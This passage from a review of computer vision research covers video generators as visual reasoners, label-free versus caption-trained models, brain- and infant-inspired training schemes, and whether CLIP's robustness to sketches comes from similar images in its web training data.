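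Veo 3 scored 0.77 for edge detection, against 0.90 for the best specialised model. When it coloured in the separate objects in simple photographs, its regions overlapped the correct ones by 0.74 on average, where 1 is perfect. It lined up the right number of animals in up to 93% of cases. It solved 78% of mazes on a 5 × 5 grid, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released months earlier. It could also complete visual analogies in which an object changed colour or size. When the object had to be reflected or rotated, Veo 3 did worse than random guessing, which would be right one time in three.

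Except for the analogies, these figures are for the best of ten attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success each time would succeed at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time, so the figures are better evidence of what Veo 3 can do than of what it does reliably. A language model also rewrites the instructions before Veo 3 receives them, and that language model probably solved the sudokus. Wiedemer and colleagues found that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture. Guo, Chen and colleagues also tested Veo 3 in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) and judged it "not yet reliable". They found that it had particular trouble with long chains of cause and effect and with abstract logic.

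### From generator to measuring instrument

Later work got more accurate results by training a generator further. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) turned Wan 2.1, a public text-to-video model, into a system called GenCeption. GenCeption takes a clean video instead of a noisy one and produces its answer in a single step. A written prompt selects the task, such as estimating the distance to every point or marking the object that a sentence describes. For most tasks, the researchers trained it only on computer-made videos, including 7,500 of their own that show animated people.

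GenCeption matched or beat specialised systems on many tasks. To find out whether generation was responsible, Wang and colleagues trained several models on the same 7,500 videos to estimate distances. On average, the smaller version of Wan (1.3 billion parameters) was wrong by 12% of the true distance, VideoMAE V2 (a masked autoencoder for video with one billion parameters) by 15%, and the first V-JEPA (0.6 billion parameters) by 28%.

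Wang and colleagues regard this as suggestive evidence that the generative task itself is essential. But the models also differed in size and original training data, and only Wan had learned from videos with text. VideoMAE V2 and V-JEPA can be compared more fairly because both were available with 0.6 billion parameters. At that size, VideoMAE V2, which predicts pixels, had an error of 17.5%, still far below V-JEPA's. Yet on Something-Something v2, Assran and colleagues report 74.3% accuracy for V-JEPA and only 56.1% for a larger VideoMAE V2, although the second figure comes from earlier work with a somewhat different procedure. Perhaps predicting pixels preserves the fine spatial detail needed to judge distances, while predicting representations is better for recognising what is happening.

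### Does vision need language?

CLIP's success suggested that a good visual representation needs captions, especially for answering questions about pictures. But CLIP had also learned from far more images than most label-free models. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) removed this difference by training both kinds of model on the same two billion web images. They gave CLIP the captions and trained the others on the images alone, mostly with DINOv2, a later version of DINO that also hides patches from the student. They then connected each frozen model to the same language model and tested each pair on 16 sets of questions about pictures.

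CLIP improved little beyond three billion parameters, while the label-free models kept improving up to seven billion, the largest size in the study. Their average score was higher than CLIP's from five billion parameters upwards. They were better on questions that depend mainly on visual detail, but at first worse on questions about charts and printed text. The largest label-free model closed this gap after training on eight billion images, counting repeats. Masked autoencoders trained on the same collection did better than the DINOv2 models on charts and text and worse on everything else.

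The label-free models still needed a language model and further training on pictures with questions before they could answer any. The creators of the image collection had also used language to choose the images, by matching their captions against a long list of concepts. So the experiment shows that the vision network doesn't need to learn from captions, but not that it can learn without people choosing its images. When Fan and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

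A smaller experiment shows what captions do contribute. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO networks of the same design on the same ten million images. With a linear classifier on top, the two scored almost the same on ImageNet (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO). CLIP was much better at distinguishing car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% against 43.0%), presumably because captions often name them. With each network connected to a language model, CLIP scored 7.5 points higher on questions about text in pictures, and the two were close on most other kinds of question.

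The two studies are consistent if captions help a model quickly learn to read and to tell similar things apart, and if enough images can make up for not having captions, at least for reading. Xie and Alanwar (2026) also conclude, in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, that a model should use language to communicate at its boundary and not as its internal representation.

### The whole image against its parts

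Scaling up label-free training exposed a different problem. In *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model for a million steps. Such a model produces one representation for the whole image and one for each patch. The patch representations matter for tasks like outlining a tumour or estimating distance, but in models with more than about 300 million parameters they got worse as training went on. According to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), each patch's representation became more like that of the whole image and lost its local information. The whole-image representation kept improving, as *HERO* (2026) notes, so ordinary classification tests would not have revealed the problem.

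The repair, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the teacher from before the decline. For every pair of patches *p* and *q* in an image, it compares the cosine similarity *G*<sub>*pq*</sub> in the current student with the similarity *G*\*<sub>*pq*</sub> in the earlier teacher, and adds an error of the form

*L*<sub>Gram</sub> = Σ<sub>*p*,*q*</sub> (*G*<sub>*pq*</sub> − *G*\*<sub>*pq*</sub>)²

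If the representations of two patches of a dog were similar to each other and unlike those of the sofa, they should stay that way. *GramLoop* (2026) explains that the representations can still change, provided that the relations between them stay the same.

DINOv3 with this repair set new records for detecting objects and for labelling every pixel of a scene, without further training of the main network. It roughly equalled the best CLIP-style models at classifying whole images. But the repair treats only one symptom, and its effects vary. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a variant with a different reference model. The variant made it much easier to match points between two views in a smaller network, but in a larger one it mainly helped recover the appearance of each patch.

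### Unfamiliar inputs

Networks can therefore learn strong general-purpose representations without labels or captions, which was still in doubt when CLIP appeared, but this does not mean they cope better with inputs unlike their training data. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where only the captions differed, CLIP and DINO did about equally well on a new set of ImageNet-style photographs (53.0% and 53.5%), and DINO did slightly better on a remake of CIFAR-10. Both tests use ordinary photographs, so they do not measure how well the networks handle sketches or unusual viewpoints.

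Human choices about the training data also affect what counts as unfamiliar. Assran and colleagues filtered their largest source of video to resemble several labelled collections, including the training part of Something-Something v2, and to remove material such as cartoons and clip art. The filtering raised average accuracy by 1.4 points. It also made the training data more like the tests, although the researchers made sure that the source contained no test videos.

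Their robot arm worked in laboratories and with objects that were new to it, but it was sensitive to the position of the camera. The researchers tried several positions by hand before they found one that worked well. They also limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, partly because larger movements were rare in the training data.

The most striking example of generalisation among the generators is GenCeption, which learned to analyse videos of people and could then handle animals and robots. But animals were missing only from the last stage of its training. It was built on Wan, which had already learned to generate video from a huge collection that almost certainly included them. Veo 3's results also reflect its training data. It separated objects better against a green background than a white one, possibly because film-makers so often use green screens.

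## The view that machine vision should copy biological perception

Large systems that learn without labels still learn very differently from animals. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video that engineers had collected, filtered and shuffled. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 hours of visual experience by age four, in one continuous stream and with very few labels. Yet children of four or five have outperformed capable vision models on difficult images, as Orhan and Lake (2024) note in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*.

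Some researchers conclude that machine vision should copy biology. If animals learn to see well from so little data, it must be because of how their visual systems are built, what they see or how they learn, and engineers could imitate any of these.

But a child sees more than the number of hours suggests. At 30 images a second, 17,500 hours comes to about 1.9 billion images, close to the two billion web images that Fan and colleagues used, although most of the child's images are nearly identical to the one before. The brain has also had a long time to adapt to visual input through evolution, since Kataoka and colleagues date advanced eyes to roughly half a billion years ago. A fair test of a biological idea should therefore include a conventional network trained on the same data, as well as simple alternatives such as adding noise or blur to the training images.

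### Prediction at every level

In the cortex, signals travel forwards, sideways between neighbouring regions, and back from later stages to earlier ones. One theory is that the sideways and backward connections carry predictions, and that the brain learns from its mistakes in predicting what it will sense next. In *Predictive Vision Model*, Piekniewski (2017) presented a network based on this principle that he and his colleagues had first described in 2016. He argued that a network trained on labelled photographs learns about textures and colours, but that a network must learn about physical causes to predict video.

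The model consists of many small, identical units. At time *t*, each unit receives a signal *P*<sub>*t*</sub>, such as a small patch of a video frame, and some context *C*<sub>*t*−1</sub> from other units. It compresses these into a shorter list of numbers, *H*<sub>*t*</sub>, and uses the list to predict its own next signal:

*H*<sub>*t*</sub> = *f*(*P*<sub>*t*</sub>, *C*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

*P̂*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *g*(*H*<sub>*t*</sub>)

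The unit then compares *P̂*<sub>*t*+1</sub> with the actual signal and adjusts its parameters to reduce the difference. Its compressed list becomes part of the signal for a unit in the next layer up, which makes predictions about a larger area. The context comes from neighbouring units and from the layers above. For example, if a ball is about to roll into an empty patch, the patch itself contains no sign of it, but a neighbouring unit's patch already contains the ball.

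Piekniewski tested how well a six-layer version could follow a green ball, a stop sign or a face through a video. Each unit had an extra output, trained with labels, that marked where the target was. With enough training, the tracker beat the best existing trackers on all three targets by all three measures. It still beat them in most cases when only a short final stage of training used labels. It also coped well with shadows, lens flare and changes in the light.

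These results show that the network could learn something useful from prediction. Piekniewski reported no comparison with a conventional deep network trained on the same videos, so it's unclear whether the feedback and sideways connections were responsible. He also didn't test whether the network could handle new kinds of object or scene. In his chart of approaches to AI, he lists predictive learning of physics as the one that generalises correctly, but he notes that it "Needs more research and development".

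In the same year, William Lotter, Gabriel Kreiman and David Cox introduced PredNet, in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and passes only the error upwards. They trained it on video from a camera on a car. It predicted the next frame better than repeating the last one did, whereas Mathieu and colleagues' network had failed to beat repetition in moving parts of a scene. Its representation also helped to estimate the car's steering angle. But most of what happens in the next frame of a driving video is familiar, so this was not much of a test of generalisation either.

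Prediction has since become a standard way to train vision models, but copying the cortex's wiring has not. V-JEPA 2 and the leading video generators use transformers, and training adjusts the whole network to reduce an overall error instead of having each unit learn from its own error. Some of the wiring might return as a way to save money. In the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, Deva Ramanan suggests that recurrence, in which a network feeds its earlier state back into itself, could give video generators a memory that doesn't grow with the length of the video. A generator needs such a memory to keep a living room looking the same when the camera returns after five minutes. Another contributor, Andrew Davison, expects efficient hardware to consist of many simple processors with their own memory and few connections between them, which would make vision systems more like brains.

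### A first stage modelled on the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons respond to edges or stripes with a particular position, width and angle. Their responses also vary at random, even when the image stays the same.

In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues compared 30 image classifiers with recordings from 102 neurons in macaque V1 (*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*). The better a network's internal activity predicted the neurons' responses, the more accurate the network was under weak adversarial attacks. The correlation was 0.85, and it was still 0.73 without the three networks trained on such attacks.

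This suggested building the similarity in. The researchers replaced the first layers of a standard network with a fixed model of V1 and trained the rest as usual. They called the result a VOneNet. Its filters are Gabor functions, which are striped patches that fade out towards the edges. In the simplest case, with vertical stripes, the filter is

*g*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x*² + *y*²)/2*s*²) · cos(2π*kx* + φ)

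where *s* sets the size of the patch, *k* sets how closely spaced the stripes are, and φ shifts them sideways. The researchers drew the sizes, angles and spacings at random from the ranges that biologists had measured in monkeys.

Half of the model's units imitate V1's "simple" cells and the other half its "complex" cells. Suppose *a* is the response of one filter and *b* is the response of the same filter with its stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Then, apart from a constant,

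simple = max(0, *a*)

complex = √(*a*² + *b*²)

If a stripe lies exactly under the first filter, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so both cells respond with 1. If the stripe moves sideways by a quarter of a cycle, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so the simple cell stops responding but the complex cell still gives 1. The complex cell responds to the stripe wherever it is within the patch.

The last step adds random noise with a variance equal to the cell's response. The researchers scaled the responses to match the average for real neurons over 25 milliseconds, 0.324 spikes. At that average, the noise has a typical size of √0.324, or about 0.57, so it is larger than the signal. The model adds this noise during both training and use.

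The researchers compared a ResNet-50 with this front end to three others: one trained normally, one trained on adversarial attacks, and one trained on images with specially designed noise and altered styles. The table gives their accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| Trained on attacks | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
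| Trained on noise and altered styles | 74.1% | 52.6% | 17.3% |
| With the V1 front end | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |

The V1 front end protected the network against attacks almost as well as training on attacks did, while reducing ordinary accuracy much less. It improved accuracy by only 1.2 points on images with noise, blur and fog, which are closer to real camera conditions. A much simpler method that used no knowledge of the brain did better. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports 46.4% accuracy on the same collection of corrupted images for a network trained on images with random speckles, though that network had an advantage because speckles resemble some of the noise in the test.

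Dapello and colleagues also removed parts of the front end one at a time. Without the random noise, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, but accuracy rose by 1.5 points on corrupted images and by 2.6 on ordinary ones. Adding only the noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of the total improvement in robustness. When the researchers drew the filters' settings from uniform ranges instead of the ones measured in monkeys, the overall average changed by only 0.4 points. So Gabor filters seem to help, but a precise match to a monkey's filters hardly mattered in this experiment. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), which used smaller images, reaches the opposite conclusion.

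Later work also simulated the processing that takes place before signals reach the cortex. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) found that adding this stage alone raised accuracy on small corrupted images by 12.3%, and that following it with a V1 stage raised accuracy by 18.5%. These are relative gains, so 18.5% would take a network from 30% accuracy to about 36%. Results on such small images are weak evidence of whether a model trained on billions of images would benefit.

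### Starting with poor sight

Newborns see poorly. Their acuity is typically below 20/600, so they need to be within 20 feet of something to see what an adult with normal sight can see from 600. They are also less sensitive to contrast and colour. This may be useful, because a learner that can't see fine detail has to rely on the overall shape of things.

Children born with cataracts provide some evidence, because their first clear view of the world, after early surgery, is sharper than a newborn's. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, cite findings that such children can tell faces apart by individual features but fail to notice changes in how the features are arranged. It is hard to know whether the sharp first view causes this, since these children also went without normal sight before surgery.

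Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, combined decades of measurements of human sight from birth to the age of 25 into a training schedule for networks. A network's simulated age increases as it trains, and the schedule alters each training image to suit that age. For acuity, it blurs the image by an amount

σ = 4 · (20/600) · *w* / (100 · *x*)

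where *w* is the width of the image in pixels and *x* is the acuity at that age, written as a fraction. For an image 224 pixels wide, σ is about 9 pixels for a newborn with 20/600 vision and 0.3 pixels for an adult with 20/20 vision. For colour, the schedule mixes the image with a grey version of itself, and the share of colour grows with age.

The treatment of contrast is less obvious. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine, and each has a certain power. The schedule removes every wave with less power than

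*T* = *P*<sub>max</sub> · β · (1 − *C*) / max(*t*/λ, 1)

where *P*<sub>max</sub> is the power of the strongest wave, *C* is the contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, *t* is the age in months, and β and λ are constants. If β is 0.0001 and *C* is 0, the network loses every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the power of the strongest. The waves that remain mostly carry the large outlines, and much of the faint texture disappears.

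Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The ordinary network had 63.0% accuracy on unaltered images and a shape bias of 34%. One version of the schedule, which raised the network's simulated age by four months with each pass through the data, increased accuracy to 65.0% and shape bias to 70%. A slower version, at one month per pass, raised shape bias to 90%, close to the 96% of human adults. A version in between had a shape bias of 83% and lost 4.3 points of accuracy on unaltered images, but it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network at the highest levels of noise, blur and bad weather.

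The researchers tried every combination of the three changes to find out which mattered most. Blur alone gave a shape bias of 41%, blur with colour 44%, contrast alone 73%, and all three together 85%. The large effect of contrast was a surprise because earlier studies had concentrated on blur, although each figure comes from a single training run.

The ordinary network was trained on the same photographs, with some random blurring and greying, so neither more data nor a little blur explains the result. In another control, the researchers kept the altered images but shuffled the ages. The network trained with the ages in the right order kept "a markedly higher shape bias" than the shuffled one. However, the researchers had chosen the three versions of the schedule from 48 combinations of settings, partly by their scores on the same shape-bias test. They made that choice on a smaller collection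 of images, though, and the settings worked on ecoset and ImageNet without further adjustment.

They also used a test that had played no part in the choice. Its 6,874 pictures show scenes, such as a forest or a market, arranged to form the shape of an object, such as a cat or a teapot. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and a network with the slow schedule named it in 36.2%. A network trained on images in altered styles, which also has a high shape bias, scored only 14.3%, so a high score on the usual shape test doesn't guarantee success on this one.

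Two older general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also scored poorly, at 15.2% and 21.2%. But they were prompted for one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels with no mention of hidden shapes, so they may have detected a shape and still labelled something else in the scene.

### Is the order necessary?

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the experiment by Lu and colleagues, but two other groups tried similar schedules. Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, used blur alone. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. They blurred the images heavily for the first 13 passes and less for the next 27, then left most of them sharp.

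| Training | Error on ordinary images | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp images only | 5.4% | 24.6% |
| Blurred first, then mostly sharp | 6.6% | 17.6% |
| A random 20% of images blurred throughout | 6.2% | 18.0% |

The last row is a control in which blurred images were scattered at random through the training. This gave about 94% of the benefit on corrupted images and reduced accuracy on ordinary ones by less. The two methods are also similar. The network lost its ability to recognise blurred images once training moved on to sharp ones, so Raj and Gandhi kept some blurred images in the later stages. By their formula, 40 out of every 200 images in the last stage were blurred, the same 20% as in the control. The order of the images therefore seems to have contributed little here.

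Raj and Gandhi's results do count against the 2018 claim by Alessandro Achille and colleagues that early blur permanently harms a network, much as covering a kitten's eye early in life permanently damages its sight. Raj and Gandhi found that early blur made performance slightly worse on ordinary images, as this claim predicts, but improved it by much more on corrupted ones.

Cai and colleagues found that the order mattered more. Their networks learned without labels from about 35,000 video frames from a camera on one young child's head. Over the first 30% of training, the images went from greyish to fully coloured and from blurred to sharp. The networks also learned to give neighbouring frames similar representations, on the assumption that what a child sees changes slowly. The researchers tested four combinations of network and training method, and compared each with standard training and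 with a version that mixed up the stages.

On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the infant-like schedule beat the mixed-up version in all four cases, and it beat standard training in three and tied in the other. In the case with the highest accuracy on the child's own video, it raised that accuracy from 54.9% to 63.0%. On uncorrupted ImageNet photographs, there were small gains in two cases and small losses in two. Standard training differed in more than its schedule, since the standard networks did not learn to match neighbouring frames.

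Shape bias rose by only 0 to 9 points over standard training. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that blur and colour do little for shape bias, because Cai and colleagues left out the contrast stage. Their networks scored between 41% and 62% on black silhouettes with three possible answers, where guessing would give 33%. Toddlers are much better at this. According to *Learning from infant perspective*, they recognise silhouettes of familiar objects about as well as realistic pictures.

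Cai and colleagues also tested their network on a version of the "visual cliff", an experiment in which babies hesitate to crawl over a sheet of glass with a drop beneath it. The network judged the depth correctly in all three computer-drawn scenes, while the mixed-up version did not. This is very weak evidence, since random guessing would get three yes-or-no questions right one time in eight.

### What one child sees

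A child's surroundings may make learning easier, regardless of how well the child sees. Young children handle the same toys for months, turning them over and holding them close. Researchers can give a network some of this experience by training it on video from head cameras.

Orhan and Lake used SAYCam, which contains 194, 141 and 137 hours of video from three children aged 6 to 31 months. They trained general-purpose networks on the video without labels, mostly with DINO, then froze the networks and tested their representations on nine tasks. These included recognising objects and places, recognising altered ImageNet pictures and marking the outlines of objects. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the score of the same kind of network trained without labels on all of ImageNet.

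| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100% |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5% |
| 194 hours from one child | 69.7% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| 200 hours from adults' head cameras | 65.6% |
| No training | 18.6% |

A network can learn a lot from a few weeks of video from one child's point of view, and videos from the other two children gave similar results. Orhan and Lake think this makes some theories of inborn knowledge less necessary, such as the idea that babies need a built-in ability to separate objects from their surroundings. The networks had no such ability at the start but learned to locate objects reasonably well.

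The controls give less support to the idea that a child's view is special. Networks trained on the same amount of video from adults did nearly as well, and those trained on YouTube clips, which are more varied, did somewhat better. The standard errors are about seven points, so the middle rows of the table may not differ. The child-trained networks also attended more to backgrounds than the ImageNet network did. A generative model that had to complete the lower half of a picture usually got the colour and rough outline right but could not draw plausible legs on a dog.

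In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, including Orhan and Lake, trained a network on video from the same child together with transcripts of what people said nearby. It learned to match some everyday words to the right objects, so the transcripts gave it a little of the help that captions give CLIP. The BabyView project has been recording families with better cameras, so its video should be less blurry and better lit than SAYCam's.

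Even so, these experiments don't reproduce a child's learning. All the SAYCam video covers only about 40 days of waking life, and Orhan and Lake estimate that a realistic amount would be roughly 100 times larger. They don't know how much more video would help. The networks also can't control what the camera records. A child can turn a toy over to see its back, but a network gets that view only if the child in the video turns the toy over.

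### Learning from a single stream

The networks in these head-camera studies still learned very differently from children. The researchers cut the video into frames, shuffled them and trained the networks on them many times. In the white paper, Yuki Asano takes a baby as his model ("no goal, no talking, no problem") and argues that a generally intelligent visual system should learn from its experience as it happens, without labels, repeated reshuffling of past experience or advance knowledge of the tasks it will face.

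This is difficult because ordinary training relies on the shuffling. Suppose a simple system keeps one number as its estimate of brightness, and moves it a tenth of the way towards the brightness of each new frame. It receives 50 frames of a bedroom with a brightness of 2 and 50 frames of a garden with a brightness of 8. If the frames arrive in random order, the estimate stays around 5. If the bedroom comes first, the estimate ends at 8 − 6 × 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 7.97, so the bedroom frames have almost no effect on it. A real network with many more numbers could store both scenes, but learning about the garden still changes parameters that it needs for the bedroom. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happened to Raj and Gandhi's network when training moved on from blurred images.

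Mixing in old examples, as they did, is the usual remedy, but it requires storing those examples and training on them again. Asano instead proposes several connected systems that change at different speeds. One would find objects, surfaces and movement in the current view. Another would track the space around the camera and separate changes in the world from changes caused by the camera's movement. A memory would keep some things briefly and others for months, and an interface would let a robot or a person use what the system had learned. Engineers could train all of these together as neural networks, but each would have its own rules for when to change.

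Today, companies usually update a model by collecting more data and training it again. Asano hopes that a continual learner could update itself with the energy of a light bulb instead of a city. This is a research programme, and he presents no experiment to show that it works. He adds that he would be happy to be wrong about bigger transformers, and he thinks larger video generators are a reasonable bet as a practical route to general vision.

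### Built-in biology against scale

The obvious reply to all these proposals is that scale has worked better, as Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" predicts. Dapello and colleagues themselves acknowledged that the latest advances in computer vision had come mostly from computing power and large labelled datasets, not from an understanding of the brain.

Shape bias seems to follow this pattern. Google's vision transformer with 22 billion parameters reached a shape bias of 87% without imitating infant vision.

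But Lu and colleagues reached 90% by training a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, on 1.5 million images. Google's model used roughly 2,700 times as many images and almost 900 times as many parameters. The smaller network is less capable in other ways, since it can recognise only 565 categories. Still, the comparison shows that a network can learn to rely on shape without as much data as Google used.

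Ramanan makes a more general case for smaller datasets, arguing that variety matters more than quantity because a network learns nothing new from a million copies of one example. Collecting huge amounts of data is the easiest way to get variety, but he thinks a network would need less if the data were well selected. He also thinks the learner itself should do the selecting, as in reinforcement learning. The head-camera results are consistent with this, since varied YouTube clips did slightly better than the same amount of video from one child. They also suggest that children have some other advantage, such as the ability to choose what to look at.

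Adding the developmental schedule to larger and larger training runs could settle the dispute. If Sutton is right, the schedule's advantage should shrink as the data grow, because the network would learn to use shape from a large and varied collection anyway. If the advantage stays the same, the schedule supplies something that more data doesn't. Lu and colleagues saw similar gains at 280,000 and 1.5 million images, but that range is too narrow to settle the question because web-scale collections are about a thousand times larger.

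For some uses of machine vision, more data can't be collected. David Fouhey, who builds vision systems for scientists, gives the example of research on how climate change affects animals' bodies. Nobody can go back to 1970 to collect more specimens, so a method that learns more from the existing ones would be valuable even if scaling up works better everywhere else.

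## Does training on web-scale data generalise, or does it cover the test?

OpenAI's CLIP recognised more than twice as many sketches as a network trained on ImageNet, although their accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP closes up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted images, such as sketches. This may be because CLIP learned what a dog looks like in a way that carries over from photographs to drawings, or because its 400 million training images included so many drawings of dogs that they covered the test.

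A finished model's score can't show which of these explanations is right. Searching its training data can't either, because the model might have scored just as well without the drawings that the search finds. Researchers therefore have to train similar models from scratch, changing one thing at a time, and compare the results. Many use LAION-400M, a part of the LAION collection with about 400 million images. A single run can take several days on eight high-end graphics processors, so these models are much smaller than today's largest.

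### Captions, training method or images?

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their source, the captions, the text prompts that describe the possible answers, and the contrastive training method. Earlier surveys had suggested that the number of training images was an unlikely cause.

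Models trained with captions were no more robust than ordinary classifiers when both learned from the same ImageNet photographs. The captions were the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 photographs. The result was the same when the caption-trained models used OpenAI's text network, which had already been trained on CLIP's 400 million captions.

They also tried the reverse, keeping a broad set of images and removing most of the language. They first trained a network on 15 million Flickr images without captions, then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted tests, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Varying the prompts in more than a hundred ways did not meaningfully improve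 robustness, and neither did contrastive training on ImageNet alone.

The remaining explanation was the source of the images. The researchers credit its diversity, but their experiments can't show whether the web images helped because they were varied or because some resembled the test images.

Part of the apparent robustness may also come from how people measure it. Measures of effective robustness usually use ImageNet as the ordinary test. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, point out that this favours models trained on other data. A model trained on Flickr images does relatively badly on ImageNet, so its predicted score on the shifted test is low and the model beats it. When they used a test drawn from the Flickr collection as the ordinary test, the ImageNet models mostly appeared more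 robust.

Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both ordinary tests at once:

logit(β) = *w*<sub>1</sub> · logit(acc<sub>1</sub>) + *w*<sub>2</sub> · logit(acc<sub>2</sub>) + *b*

Here β is the predicted accuracy, acc<sub>1</sub> and acc<sub>2</sub> are the accuracies on the two ordinary tests, *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and *b* are fitted constants, and logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On a remake of CIFAR-10, ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points when the prediction used CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, but only 0.6 points when it used both tests. The gains of CLIP-style models also shrank. CLIP still recognises sketches just as well, but the result suggests that much of its advantage is what one should expect from a model with different training data, which again raises the question of what that data contained.

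### Removing the closest matches

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* looked for training images that closely resembled the test images, comparing them by their representations in an existing CLIP model, which reflect both content and style. About 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised up to 69% of sketches that had near-duplicates in its training data, but 35% of those with no close match.

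This correlation is weak evidence of copying, because sketches that appear often on the web may also be unusually clear or typical. So the researchers removed the matching images and retrained the model. They started with about 200 million LAION images, left after removing duplicates, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch. For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION image above 0.6. The remaining collection was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet was.

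Removing close matches to the test sketches took 8.3 million images out of the training data and lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary images would be expected to score about 14%. Doing the same for renditions, such as paintings and toys, removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. With close matches to six tests removed at once, the model still recognised 44.1% of the sketches and 67.9% of the renditions.

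Near-duplicates therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's success. But the researchers deleted only images that closely resembled the test images. They removed sketches that looked like the dog in the test, but left sketches of many other animals and objects. They acknowledged this and said they could not remove a whole style without a reliable way to recognise it.

### Removing a whole style

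Several of the same researchers later built such a tool. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 images from standard tests. They classed an image as natural if it kept the fine texture of real things, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches and cartoons. Collages, pictures of text and other mixed cases went into a third group. They trained classifiers on these labels, used them to sort the 200 million images, and kept only the images classified with very high confidence. This produced separate collections of 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

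They then trained CLIP models on equal numbers of images from different mixtures. They also removed misplaced images from the tests, since some collections of drawings contained photographs. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training data (57 million images) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
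| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without sketches and other renditions lost more than half its accuracy on them, but it was slightly more accurate on natural images than the model trained on the random sample. Its effective robustness on renditions of ImageNet classes, including sketches, was much lower than that of models trained on ordinary LAION samples.

Besides renditions, the researchers had removed all the mixed and uncertain cases from the natural collection, and these made up nearly two-thirds of LAION. This general loss of variety is unlikely to be the main reason the model's accuracy fell, because adding back renditions alone restored it (second row of the table).

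Some knowledge did carry over from photographs to renditions such as drawings. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But adding a small number of renditions improved that accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

### Why the two results differ

Removing near-duplicates of the test sketches lowered accuracy by about five points, while removing the whole style lowered accuracy on renditions by more than half. These results are compatible because the model in the near-duplicate experiment had still seen many renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their new classifiers to the collection that remained after near-duplicates for all six tests were removed. They found that at least 6.4% of it, more than 11 million images, consisted of renditions, compared with at least 7.9% of the original collection.

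A model that has seen photographs of dogs and cats, but drawings only of cats, may be able to work out what a drawing of a dog looks like. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this intermediate case in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained CLIP models on photographs, then added images in other styles, such as clip art and paintings, while keeping the total number of images about the same. The test always used sketches from the same classes.

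| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of unrelated classes | 36.9% |
| The same styles, plus sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

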